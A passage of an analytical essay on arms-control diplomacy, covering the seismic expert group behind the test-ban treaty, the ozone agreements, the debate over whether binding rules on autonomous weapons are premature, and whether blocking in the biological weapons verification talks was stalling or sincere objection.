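The politics changed between these two tests. The Soviet Union had wanted the GSE to move in small steps, and for many years its experts had not attended technical workshops outside Geneva. In July 1986, the year after Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador suggested that countries exchange waveforms as well. Soviet experts began to travel, and by 1989 the group had redesigned its system around the new technology.

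The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, and the United States and Britain suspended testing in 1992. In August 1993 the conference decided to negotiate a ban. The talks began in January 1994, and on 10 September 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) by 158 votes to 3.

The negotiators used much of the GSE's work. They adopted its plan for a single data centre and chose most of the 50 main seismic stations from those in the third test. The GSE also proposed the network of supporting stations, which the negotiators changed only slightly before settling on 120. The prototype data centre in Arlington kept running after the talks ended, until the treaty's organisation in Vienna could take over its software.

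Ringdal was the GSE's scientific secretary for all of its twenty years and Console was also a member, so both are describing work they took part in. Others give the group similar credit. Patricia Lewis, in her foreword to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), describes the GSE as preparing the ground for the negotiations. Woo and Hoell go further in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*, arguing that the group kept the idea of a ban alive while governments lacked the will for one, and that its shared technical understanding later made agreement easier.

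A strong norm against nuclear testing has also followed the treaty. States had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996, but in the 25 years after the treaty, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons.

### The ozone agreements

Governments moved faster to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 obliged them to cooperate on research and to take appropriate measures, but it did not limit any chemical. It was legally binding, so it isn't soft law in the usual sense, although Abbott and Snidal would call it soft because it was so imprecise. Its negotiators had tried to agree to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which scientists suspected of destroying ozone. They failed because the United States and its allies wanted to restrict aerosol sprays, as they had already done at home, while the European Community preferred a cap on production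 capacity, which its factories could meet easily.

The governments agreed to keep talking and aim to reach a protocol in 1987. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. At workshops in 1986, delegates could examine costs and possible controls without having to defend a negotiating position. That September DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would support international limits. Formal negotiations began in December, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out.

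### What the successful forums had

The GSE worked on a question that experts could answer. Seismologists can measure how small an explosion a network will detect, and a government that distrusts the result can repeat the analysis. Few disputes over weapons are like this. More data may help two governments understand a weapon, but it can't settle a disagreement about how much control a soldier should have over it.

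The group also produced software, technical specifications and a list of stations that had worked in practice. Negotiators could use these years later, whereas a summary of delegates' views would be less useful to them. The International AI Safety Report, which collects expert evidence for governments, resembles the GSE's written reports but has no equivalent of its global tests.

The United States paid an estimated 30 million dollars a year to run the Arlington centre, which had about 50 full-time staff. National laboratories did most of the research between the group's sessions in Geneva. A working group of diplomats that meets for ten days a year has no comparable staff, funding or research support.

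Finally, the interests of powerful states changed in both cases. The end of the Cold War made new warheads less urgent. In the ozone talks, American companies faced possible controls at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face them too.

### Did talk change the politics?

The order of events weakens the claim that the GSE brought about the test ban. The group had its basic design by 1978 and ran a global test in 1984, but negotiations did not begin for another ten years. The Soviet position in the group changed after a new leader took power in Moscow, so in that case politics changed the expert talks rather than the reverse.

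The group may have helped governments to put off a ban. Schmalberger (1991), in *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, wrote before the negotiations started that the verification issue could also hide a lack of political will. A government that wanted to keep testing could send good seismologists to Geneva and say that the science was not ready. An observer in 1985 would have seen nine years of meetings, a series of reports and no treaty talks, and could reasonably have concluded that the GSE was a way to avoid negotiating a ban.

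Besides the seismic network, the CTBT negotiators designed three others, which detect sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air and airborne radioactivity. Ringdal and colleagues write that experts from different countries had shared little knowledge of these methods before the talks. The negotiators still agreed on 151 stations for the three networks in less than three years. They had the seismic network as a model, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that once the major powers wanted a treaty, their experts could settle technical questions quickly, even without two decades of joint work.

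Agreement among the experts also did not resolve the political disputes. The negotiators struggled most over when the treaty should take effect, and eventually required 44 named states to ratify it first. The seismologists had persuaded one another and many diplomats, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, and Woo and Hoell list doubts about verification among the main reasons. Thirty years after its adoption, the treaty is still not in force.

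The ozone workshops are a better example of talk that may have changed governments' positions, because those positions shifted during the workshops. But the news from Antarctica and DuPont's announcement came within the same eighteen months, so it is hard to separate the workshops' effect from theirs.

The more modest claim that discussion prepares governments to act when politics allows it holds up better. Suppose that a monitoring system takes five years to design, a treaty takes another three to negotiate, and the major powers are willing for only four years. If they start the design only when they become willing, they need eight years and run out of time. If experts have already done four years of the design work, the governments can finish the design in one year and negotiate the treaty in the remaining three.

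The opportunity for a test ban was probably short. France and China were still testing during the negotiations, and by 1999 most US senators opposed the treaty. The GSE took 17 years to get from its first report to a working prototype. Experts starting in 1993, with faster computers and more urgency, would surely have needed less time, though nobody can say how much less. So the group's work may have made the difference between a treaty in 1996 and none, or it may only have made the treaty easier to reach and its monitoring better.

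Brazil and Norway have since proposed a similar expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* reports that officials presenting the plan said such work was neither a substitute for disarmament nor a prerequisite for it. If governments accepted that, they could no longer cite unfinished technical work as their reason for not disarming.

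## The view that binding rules would come too early or do harm

One of the main reasons governments give for refusing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons is that states have not yet agreed on what these weapons are or shown that existing law fails to cover them. Some add that a treaty would do harm, because it would hold back weapons that could spare civilians, or would restrain only the governments that complied with it. If they are right, a forum may be working as it should even when it produces no treaty.

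The governments that hold this view are few but powerful. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts only about a dozen opponents of a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* also lists China, India, Japan and the United Kingdom as opposed or undecided.

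### No rules, or no binding ones

These governments do not all want the same thing. The United States has preferred voluntary rules, and in February 2023 it launched a Political Declaration on military AI. Its measures include rigorous testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The United States told the UN Secretary-General, who had asked governments for their views on autonomous weapons, that more than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by May 2024.

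Russia also objects to most voluntary rules. In its reply to the Secretary-General, it called talks on "rules of behaviour" for autonomous weapons premature. In a June 2026 paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) complained that nobody had settled who decides whether a use is "responsible", and that standards of responsible use would lock in the lead of the countries promoting them. Russia is willing to talk, and could accept guiding principles if every state agreed to them. But the Russian Federation (2024) told the other members of the CCW that it wants the talks on autonomous weapons to keep a "discussion mandate".

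India is closer to the treaty's supporters. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2024) said that India favours binding arms control treaties as a matter of principle, but that "much more work is required" before negotiations on this one. India could support a politically binding text in the meantime.

| Government | Binding treaty | Voluntary rules | Main stated reasons |
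|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not yet | Yes, and it has proposed some | Existing law applies, and bans could hold back more precise weapons |
| India | Yes in principle, after more work | Yes | States need shared definitions first |
| Israel | Sees no gap for one to fill | Open to outcomes that all states accept | Existing law is sufficient |
| Russia | No | Mostly no | Existing law is sufficient, and there is no agreed definition |

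A voluntary text could satisfy the American and Indian governments without satisfying the Russian one.

### Definitions and civilian technology

Russia argues that it is too early even to discuss restrictions until states share a "basic language". It wants a definition that scientists, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists all understand in the same way, and that covers future weapons without limiting peaceful research. The definition it proposes covers only a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that works without any operator involvement.

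The American military's definition is much wider. It covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if someone is supervising and can override it. The Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, therefore counts as autonomous, but it would probably fall outside Russia's definition because sailors supervise it. Russia's exemption for ordnance might also exclude drones that blow themselves up on a target. India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) proposes a scope that leaves out all weapons already in use under human supervision.

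Stop Killer Robots replies that states should leave the definition to the treaty negotiations. This makes sense, because the definition determines which weapons the rules will cover, and no government is likely to accept one before it has seen the rules. The Pentagon already uses its own definition, without international agreement, to decide which weapons need approval from senior officials. The lack of an agreed definition is therefore a weak reason not to start negotiations, though it will probably make them hard.

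A related objection is that nobody can separate the military technology from the civilian. Software that helps a drone recognise a vehicle could also help a delivery robot avoid one. India wants any rules to cover the use and effects of weapons, not the technology in them, so that countries keep access to it for peaceful purposes. Russia warns of "discriminatory" export controls.

Treaties can deal with this problem by regulating purposes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, so companies can still make chlorine to treat water. India's concern is therefore more a requirement for a treaty to meet than a reason to have none. However, purposes are harder for inspectors to verify than the number of missiles a country has.

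### Existing law and better weapons

The law of war already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions when they attack. The United States points out that these duties fall on the people who use a weapon, whatever its software does. It wants the CCW's working group to clarify how the law applies before asking whether it has gaps. Israel went further in 2024, calling existing law a "sufficient legal framework" and denying that it requires "human control".

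Jurist reported that a majority of governments at the November conference argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The history of the CCW supports their view, because governments added specific limits on mines and incendiary weapons even though general rules protecting civilians were already in place. Under a specific rule, a commander knows in advance what is forbidden, whereas the general rule on excessive harm requires a new judgement about each attack.

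Russia has itself argued for specific rules on another technology. In the UN cyber talks, the Russian Federation (2020) said that existing principles do not settle who may apply them, how, and in which circumstances, and called for a "specialized international legal instrument" to do so. One could make the same argument about autonomous weapons. Russia might answer that the law on weapons is much more developed than that on computer networks, but it clearly does not believe that existing law is enough for every new technology.

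The United States also argues that new bans could lead to more civilian deaths by impeding "smart" weapons and favouring the "dumb" ones that armies have now. Russia adds that machines do not make errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. CNAS, an American think tank, made a similar argument in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), saying that bans based on the current state of technology "make little sense" because the technology may improve.

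The concern that binding rules would keep precise weapons out of service is a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but many supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some and regulate the rest. In 2023 the United States and six allies proposed draft articles that take the same approach. Under these articles, for example, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, and must give operators clear controls and proper training. Having proposed such rules itself, the United States could hardly argue that they would keep precise weapons out of service.

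### Cheating and false assurance

Another objection, the false-assurance argument, is that nobody could check whether states were complying. On some drones, only the software determines whether the weapon waits for a person to approve an attack, and an army could change that software after inspectors left. An honest government would then give up a weapon that a dishonest one kept. It might also trust the treaty and neglect its defences, which would leave it worse off than if it had never signed.

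The four governments put little emphasis on this view in their recent papers on autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) reported something close to it, summarising the State Department's position as a fear that a treaty would hobble "those countries that actually comply". The United States made a similar argument in 2001 against a protocol on inspections for biological weapons.

The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships after the First World War, is historical evidence for the danger. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites historians who say Japan broke the treaty systematically and often in secret. Its cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced. The United States failed to detect most of the violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.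 Two American aircraft carriers were also close to 3,000 tons over the limit.

However, some treaties have worked with weak verification or none. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas but did not require inspections, and the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation was probably a bigger reason for this than the treaty, since Italy had used gas in the 1930s against Ethiopia, which could not respond in kind.

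Negotiators can also choose a rule that is easier to check. From 1954 governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but ships discharged at least three times the legal amount. In 1978 they began to require separate ballast-water tanks, which inspectors could see in port. As Downs and colleagues recount, compliance became almost perfect, in part because each day of detention cost a tanker's operator about $20,000.

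This solution would not transfer directly to autonomous drones, because they do not call at foreign ports. A treaty could instead require weapons to record who approved each attack. The United States has said that automatic logs could help investigators examine how a weapon performed and how soldiers used it. But a government would still have to hand over the logs, and others would have to trust that nobody had altered them.

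### Treaties that ask for little

Downs and colleagues wrote their article to dispute the work of more hopeful scholars, who had found that states generally comply with treaties even with little enforcement and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. An orchestra that has stopped rehearsing may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

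"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and so the larger the punishment needed to deter it.

Suppose a government plans to build 20 autonomous submarines and gains 1 point from each one above a treaty's limit. If it cheats, other states have an even chance of finding out and retaliating, which would lose it 8 points. The expected penalty for cheating is therefore 4 points.

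| Treaty limit | Submarines given up | Gain from cheating | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Complies |
| 17 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Complies |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | Cheats |

Governments that foresee this will agree on a limit of 17 or more rather than attempt 10. Anyone who studied their treaties would find perfect compliance but very little disarmament. If inspections made detection certain, the expected penalty would rise to 8, and a limit of 13 would hold.

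In the researchers' example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

They find the same pattern in arms control. SALT II, the American–Soviet agreement of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly as both sides had planned. They also cite research which found that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

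If this is right, the form of a forum matters less than the interests of its members. Changing "discuss" to "negotiate" in a mandate may give a text legal force, but it won't make reluctant governments accept stricter limits. The prohibitions in the American draft articles, for example, mostly restate what the law of war already forbids. States would probably comply with a treaty based on them because it would add few new limits.

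The argument also weakens the fear that a treaty would put governments that comply at a disadvantage to those that cheat. That could happen only under a demanding treaty that can't be enforced, and Downs and colleagues expect governments to sign few of those.

Downs and colleagues do accept that institutions can matter to some extent. When governments agreed on deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also changed how they settled disputes. The losing country could previously block a ruling, but in the new World Trade Organization a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. Downs and colleagues also suggest limiting membership to states that are unlikely to cheat, so that they can set and enforce a higher standard. This is an argument for leaving a blocked forum, although they admit that they do not know how often governments actually have to choose between deep commitments and wide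 membership.

The theory is difficult to test because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. The political scientist Beth Simmons, who reviewed later research, called the statistical methods for dealing with this problem "highly imperfect". The nuclear agreements of the late 1980s and early 1990s seem to be an exception to the theory, since they made deep cuts with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. That may be correct, but if changed interests can explain every exception, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

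### The American rejection of global AI governance

On AI in general, the US government objects more to international control itself than to its timing. Axios (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), delivered in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that AI governance serves the needs of particular people "and so it must be local". He also argued that bureaucracies and central control would spoil the benefits of adopting AI, as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

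CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes other reasons. Kratsios has dismissed concern about existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation", and the administration wants other countries to adopt American technology and standards. That aim gives a government a commercial reason to oppose international rules, whatever it thinks of their merits.

The US administration still accepts some international cooperation. It endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration a year after refusing to sign the one from the Paris summit. Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, infers that it will accept coordination as long as nothing constrains it. That fits the general pattern, but the Paris declaration was also voluntary, so legal force alone cannot explain the refusal to sign it. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that the White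 House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to working with others on certain security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026).

Helberg concedes part of the case for international rules by making this exception. An AI system built in one country can harm people in another, whose government may have no power over the company that built it. More years of discussion are unlikely to resolve this dispute, because the administration objects to the kind of authority involved rather than the state of the evidence.

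### From too early to too late

In its *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015), the United States said states needed to do more work to establish a common understanding of autonomous weapons. The State Department (2023) still thought it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty, and the government repeated this in 2024.

Meanwhile, part of the American reasoning changed. The United States' *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) records American diplomats insisting that the talks were about future weapons, not existing defences such as Patriot and Aegis. By 2024 the government was citing the same systems as evidence that armies had used autonomous weapons for decades without legal controversy. Each argument may be reasonable on its own, but a government that uses the first before a weapon enters service and the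 second afterwards will never think a treaty is due.

Supporters of a treaty fear that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," as Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer said in November (Associated Press, via ABC News). They are also wary of voluntary rules as a first step. Human Rights Watch (2019) predicted that CCW members would spend years negotiating every word of a political declaration and then stop there.

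### Signs of a sincere objection

A government that sincerely thinks a treaty is premature should be able to say what would make it timely. The United States has partly done so by proposing that states clarify the existing law and then look for gaps, but it has not said what would count as a gap or set a date for deciding. India has not said how much more work it wants.

A government that works to remove the obstacle it complains about is also showing a good sign. The American draft articles and India's detailed proposals on scope count in those two governments' favour. A government worried about cheating should support inspections, or at least research on them. Russia opposes any mandatory international mechanism for reviewing new weapons and wants states to exchange information only voluntarily. It would therefore have a weak case if it cited poor verification as a reason against a treaty.

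A sincere objector should apply the same principle even when it is inconvenient. Russia's support for a cyber treaty counts against its sincerity. India's record is mixed. It says it favours binding treaties, but the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists it among only five states that voted against a resolution asking for a report on autonomous weapons. Ray's later statement suggests that India had a sincere reason, because it wants to keep the subject in the CCW and fears that parallel talks would produce conflicting rules.

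Governments that prefer voluntary rules can show they are sincere by following those rules even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The Pentagon requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A record of weapons cancelled or redesigned after these reviews would be better evidence of sincerity than the policy itself.

How a government acts after others meet its objection is the most telling sign of whether the objection was real. The working group could agree on a definition by 2028. If Russia then accepted talks on restrictions, that would be strong evidence that the lack of a definition had been a real obstacle. If Russia called the talks premature for some new reason, its earlier complaint would look more like one of the invented constraints in the experiment on false negotiators.

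## Can stalling be told from honest disagreement? The biological weapons verification talks

Nobody can yet say whether Russia's objections to rules on autonomous weapons are sincere, because nobody has satisfied them. The talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons offer a longer record, dating from 1992. Since then, the United States, Russia and Iran have each blocked something that most other members wanted, and other governments have had time to answer some of their objections.

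### Four tests

Four questions help to tell whether a state that blocks an agreement objects to its terms or to any agreement:

- Does the state propose an alternative that it would accept?
- Does it move when others meet its objections?
- Does it act elsewhere as its argument implies?
- Does it also oppose talks that could settle the matter?

Suppose a government objects that inspectors would learn its drug companies' secrets. If that is its real worry, it should be able to draft rules to protect the secrets, and it should drop the objection if others accept them. It should be just as wary of inspectors under other treaties, or explain why biology is different. It should also welcome a trial factory visit, which would show how much inspectors can learn. A government that wants no agreement has reason to avoid all of this, since any of it might bring one closer.

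The tests can mislead, since a government may count on others to reject its alternative, or contradict itself because its ministries disagree.

Some tests also give stronger evidence of stalling than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of states that want no agreement refuse to move after a concession, compared with 20 per cent of states that only dislike the terms. If an observer initially thinks the two explanations equally likely, a refusal makes the odds four to one that the state wants no agreement. If 40 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second fail to propose an alternative, that failure shifts the even odds only to four to three. The observer can't simply multiply these odds when a state fails several tests, because one cause, such as a ministry with too few experts, might explain all the failures.

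### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. It has 189 members but no mechanism for checking whether they comply. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

Chemical and nuclear inspectors can compare how much material enters a plant with how much leaves it. This is harder in biology because living organisms reproduce and die, as CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) explains. A few cells from a freezer can fill a fermenter within days, and the same fermenter can make a vaccine. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the BWC therefore bans by purpose, and allows germs and toxins only in types and quantities that a peaceful use justifies. (CBW Events is the name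 under which Richard Guthrie, an independent analyst, publishes daily reports from the meetings.)

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of the three states the text names as its custodians, a role Russia has inherited. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a civilian research organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

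*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that defectors, rather than the convention, revealed the programme. The first important defector reached Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four of the institutes in January 1991 and left convinced that the Soviet Union was developing weapons, although their hosts denied it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

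Both sides of the argument over verification cite this history. Supporters say it shows that a ban needs inspectors, while opponents reply that a state able to hide so much could hide it from inspectors too. The 1991 visits are slightly better evidence for the supporters, since the experts learned a lot in a few days, but they knew where to look because of a defector. The history also shows that a government's public support for a treaty reveals little about its intentions.

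### From an expert study to a draft protocol

In 1991 the BWC's members asked a group of government experts to study verification from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, assessed 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993. Some, such as declarations and satellite images, did not require site visits, while others involved visiting a site to interview staff, check records or take samples. The experts reported in September 1993 that some measures would make the convention more effective.

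This looked like a success for discussion without a mandate to negotiate. Members held a special conference in 1994 to consider the report, and created the Ad Hoc Group. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the group at first had only to develop the VEREX measures and explore whether a binding instrument was possible. In 1996 the members gave it a mandate to negotiate one. The group met 24 times between January 1995 and August 2001.

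In early 2001 delegates still disagreed on several issues. In late March the chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued a complete text with his own compromises, Brugger reported that summer in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*. The text centred on an international system of declarations, visits and investigations.

A government with a vaccine factory, for example, would declare it each year to a new international organisation, describing the work done there and the main equipment. The organisation could then pick the factory at random for a visit, and inspectors would compare what they saw with the declaration. A member that accused the factory of growing anthrax for weapons could ask for an investigation, which would give the inspectors wider access. Even then, the managers could cover equipment or withhold documents to protect trade secrets.

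These measures would make cheating riskier, though they could not prove that the factory was free of weapons work. A government with a secret programme would have to either declare the building, which might bring a visit, or leave it out and risk a defector or a satellite image revealing an undeclared site.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, told the group that the United States could not support the draft. He said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001)). The Arms Control Association reported that he ruled out the text "even with changes" and would not endorse further negotiations along these lines.

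Any change that answered one of Mahley's two main complaints would make the other worse. Longer visits and more sampling, for example, would improve the chance of catching a cheat but expose more secrets. A government could honestly conclude that no design would both catch cheats and protect secrets well enough. But a government that wanted to stall could use the same complaints to reject any design.

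Other experienced Americans judged the same problem differently. James Leonard, who had helped negotiate the 1972 convention for the United States, testified to Congress that month. He granted that the protocol was imperfect but said "our interests would be served" by completing it, according to the introduction to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley 2001). The American position had also changed with the presidency. In 1998 Bill Clinton had called for an international inspection system for biological weapons. George W. Bush's administration, which took office in January 2001, reviewed the policy before rejecting the draft.

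Some opponents of the protocol argue that the talks would have failed anyway, because governments that wanted a weaker convention were holding out for their own demands. They may be right, but the American announcement ended the bargaining before anyone could find out whether those governments would have given way in the last weeks.

The Ad Hoc Group was therefore a real negotiation that failed. It had a full draft and a mandate that, as *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* pointed out, was "without limit of time". Its authority to negotiate did not rule out stalling, because anyone who wanted to delay the protocol could have done so during six years of sessions.

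### The review conference of 2001

The members met again on 19 November 2001 for a review conference. John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, started the argument by naming states that he said were violating the convention. The United States wanted the final declaration to mention violations, and Iran led the governments that objected to its wording.

The United States also proposed voluntary measures for each government to carry out at home. Then, late on the last afternoon, 7 December, it asked the conference to end the Ad Hoc Group and its mandate. Rissanen's *Anger After The Ambush* describes general shock, partly at the timing. The members suspended the conference for almost a year. One European official told the Arms Control Association that Bolton "clearly knew what the reaction" would be, and called it "sabotage" not to have raised the idea earlier.

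In early 2002, NTI, an American group that works on nuclear and biological threats, noted that the United States was still resisting formal multilateral negotiations, even ones to develop its own proposals. This had divided it from other Western countries.

The conference resumed on 11 November 2002 and ended four days later with a single decision, to hold three weeks of meetings in each of the next three years. Sims (2003) complained in *Biological Disarmament Diplomacy in The Doldrums* that the conference had abandoned all its other responsibilities. The Arms Control Association reported that it was the first BWC review conference to produce no final declaration. But the conference left the Ad Hoc Group's mandate unchanged, so on paper the BWC still has a body with the authority to negotiate a verification protocol, although the group has never met again.

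### Meetings without power to decide

Officials at the new meetings had a mandate only to discuss. From 2003 to 2005 they talked about national laws, laboratory security, disease outbreaks and codes of conduct for scientists. These subjects were worthwhile, but none dealt with verification. The members renewed the arrangement after each review conference.

The meetings did keep some cooperation going. Members have promised to exchange information each year on their laboratories and vaccine plants, and by December 2025 a record 117 had done so that year. But verification suffered from the long gap. In August 2025 CBW Events reported that nobody had examined the technical side thoroughly since VEREX finished in 1993. Delegates did not share an understanding of what "verification" and "compliance" mean for this convention. Disagreement about these terms does not easily explain why members went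 two decades without negotiating about them.

Iran became the main obstacle in this period. Guthrie writes that Iran used the consensus rule to considerably weaken the results of the 2016 and 2022 review conferences. The 2016 conference could not agree on a work programme and left the task to a meeting the following year.

The 2022 conference nevertheless created a working group to strengthen the convention, whose seven topics include compliance and verification. Members gave the group 15 working days a year for four years and told it to work by consensus and recommend measures to the next review conference. They also decided in principle to develop two permanent bodies, one to advise them on new science and one to help poorer members use biology for peaceful purposes.

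### Russia's objection of December 2024

By the end of 2024, members had nearly agreed to create the two bodies. The group's chair, Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer, proposed that a special conference set them up in 2025 while work on verification continued. On the evening of 12 December, the day before the session closed, Russia halted the closed consultations. CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) describes how Russia raised the legal question of whether one paragraph of the 2022 decision also applied to the two bodies. Meyer took this to mean that members would have to finish every other topic first.

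CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) reproduces in full the speech he gave the next morning. He warned that the new bodies would "at best – be born old", and said that he used to think the devil was only in the details but now saw it had come into the room. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, rejected Russia's interpretation of the decision. Thirty-nine governments, most of them European, set out their own interpretation in writing.

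Delegates ended the session without adopting even a procedural report. Delegates by custom do not name a state that objects in closed consultations, so Belgium asked the objecting state to identify itself. The chair closed the meeting shortly afterwards. Russia later said that it had already raised its nameplate to speak.

Three days later, the Russian delegation told the convention's annual meeting that the BWC needed a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". In *Statement by Konstantin Vorontsov, Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2024) cited VEREX against delegations that call the convention unverifiable. He also listed several Russian proposals, including a scientific advisory committee, though his delegation had just blocked the conference that was to create a body for scientific advice.

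### The sessions of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Meyer put all seven topics and both new bodies into one draft, which largely addressed Russia's complaint about the order of work. On verification, the draft proposed only another discussion group, which would meet for 20 days a year at a cost of about $600,000, roughly 30 per cent of the convention's annual budget.

Members had hoped to finish in December 2025. The draft was 29 pages long, and its first three pages were mostly procedural. Delegates had reached page 8 after two days, had not finished page 9 after three, and ended the week on page 21. Russia asked for the floor more often than any other delegation. Guthrie, who was in the room, could not tell whether this was a careful effort to improve the text or a plan to use up the time. Iran kept proposing amendments that had found no support in earlier sessions, according to CBW Events' *Closure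 of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

An extra session in February 2026 raised the share of provisionally agreed text from about 60 to 75 per cent. The chair firmly rejected the Russian delegation's suggestion that this was only a "first reading", according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States tried to limit verification to the articles that ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. Many delegations wanted verification to cover more, and some wanted it to include the promise to share peaceful technology.

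By the end of August the agreed share had reached 93.5 per cent, counting paragraphs that delegates had accepted only informally. This figure overstates the progress made, because these agreements are as provisional as those in the CCW. On the first morning of that session, delegations had refused to confirm several passages that they had accepted in private. The remaining text also covered some of the oldest disputes, such as whether importing countries may challenge export controls.

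Several states caused difficulty in August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" and objected to letting donors outside the membership, such as the European Union, pay for assistance projects. It alone held out against wording on a fair geographical balance among the experts. Iran and Russia had announced a week earlier that they would cooperate more closely in several forums, including this one. On his last working day in Geneva, Bencini warned that without an agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

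The working group's last session opened on 7 December 2026 and must finish by 11 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). If the delegates adopt the report, the 2027 review conference must approve it, again by consensus. On Guthrie's hopeful timetable, substantive negotiations would start only after the following review conference, due in 2032, forty years after VEREX first met.

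### Applying the tests

| Test | United States, 2001–02 | Russia, 2024–26 | Iran, 2016–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes an alternative it would accept | Only voluntary national measures | Yes, but one that others are likely to block | Yes, in detailed amendments |
| Moves when others meet its objections | Ruled out any change to the text | Partly, with the main evidence due in December 2026 | Sometimes |
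| Acts elsewhere as its argument implies | Mostly | Poorly | Mostly |
| Opposes talks that could settle the matter | Yes | Yes, several times | Sometimes |

In 2001 the United States did not want a binding protocol on any terms then available. The clearest sign is that it refused to develop even its own ideas in formal talks. If it had honestly been worried about weak inspections, it would have had a reason to look for better ones, most obviously in the Ad Hoc Group.

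The United States' conduct elsewhere is easier to defend. It had accepted inspections of its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it was not hostile to all inspectors, and there are good technical reasons to think biology is harder to inspect. But the United States had more to protect than its companies' secrets. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed several undisclosed American biodefence projects, including one in which the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

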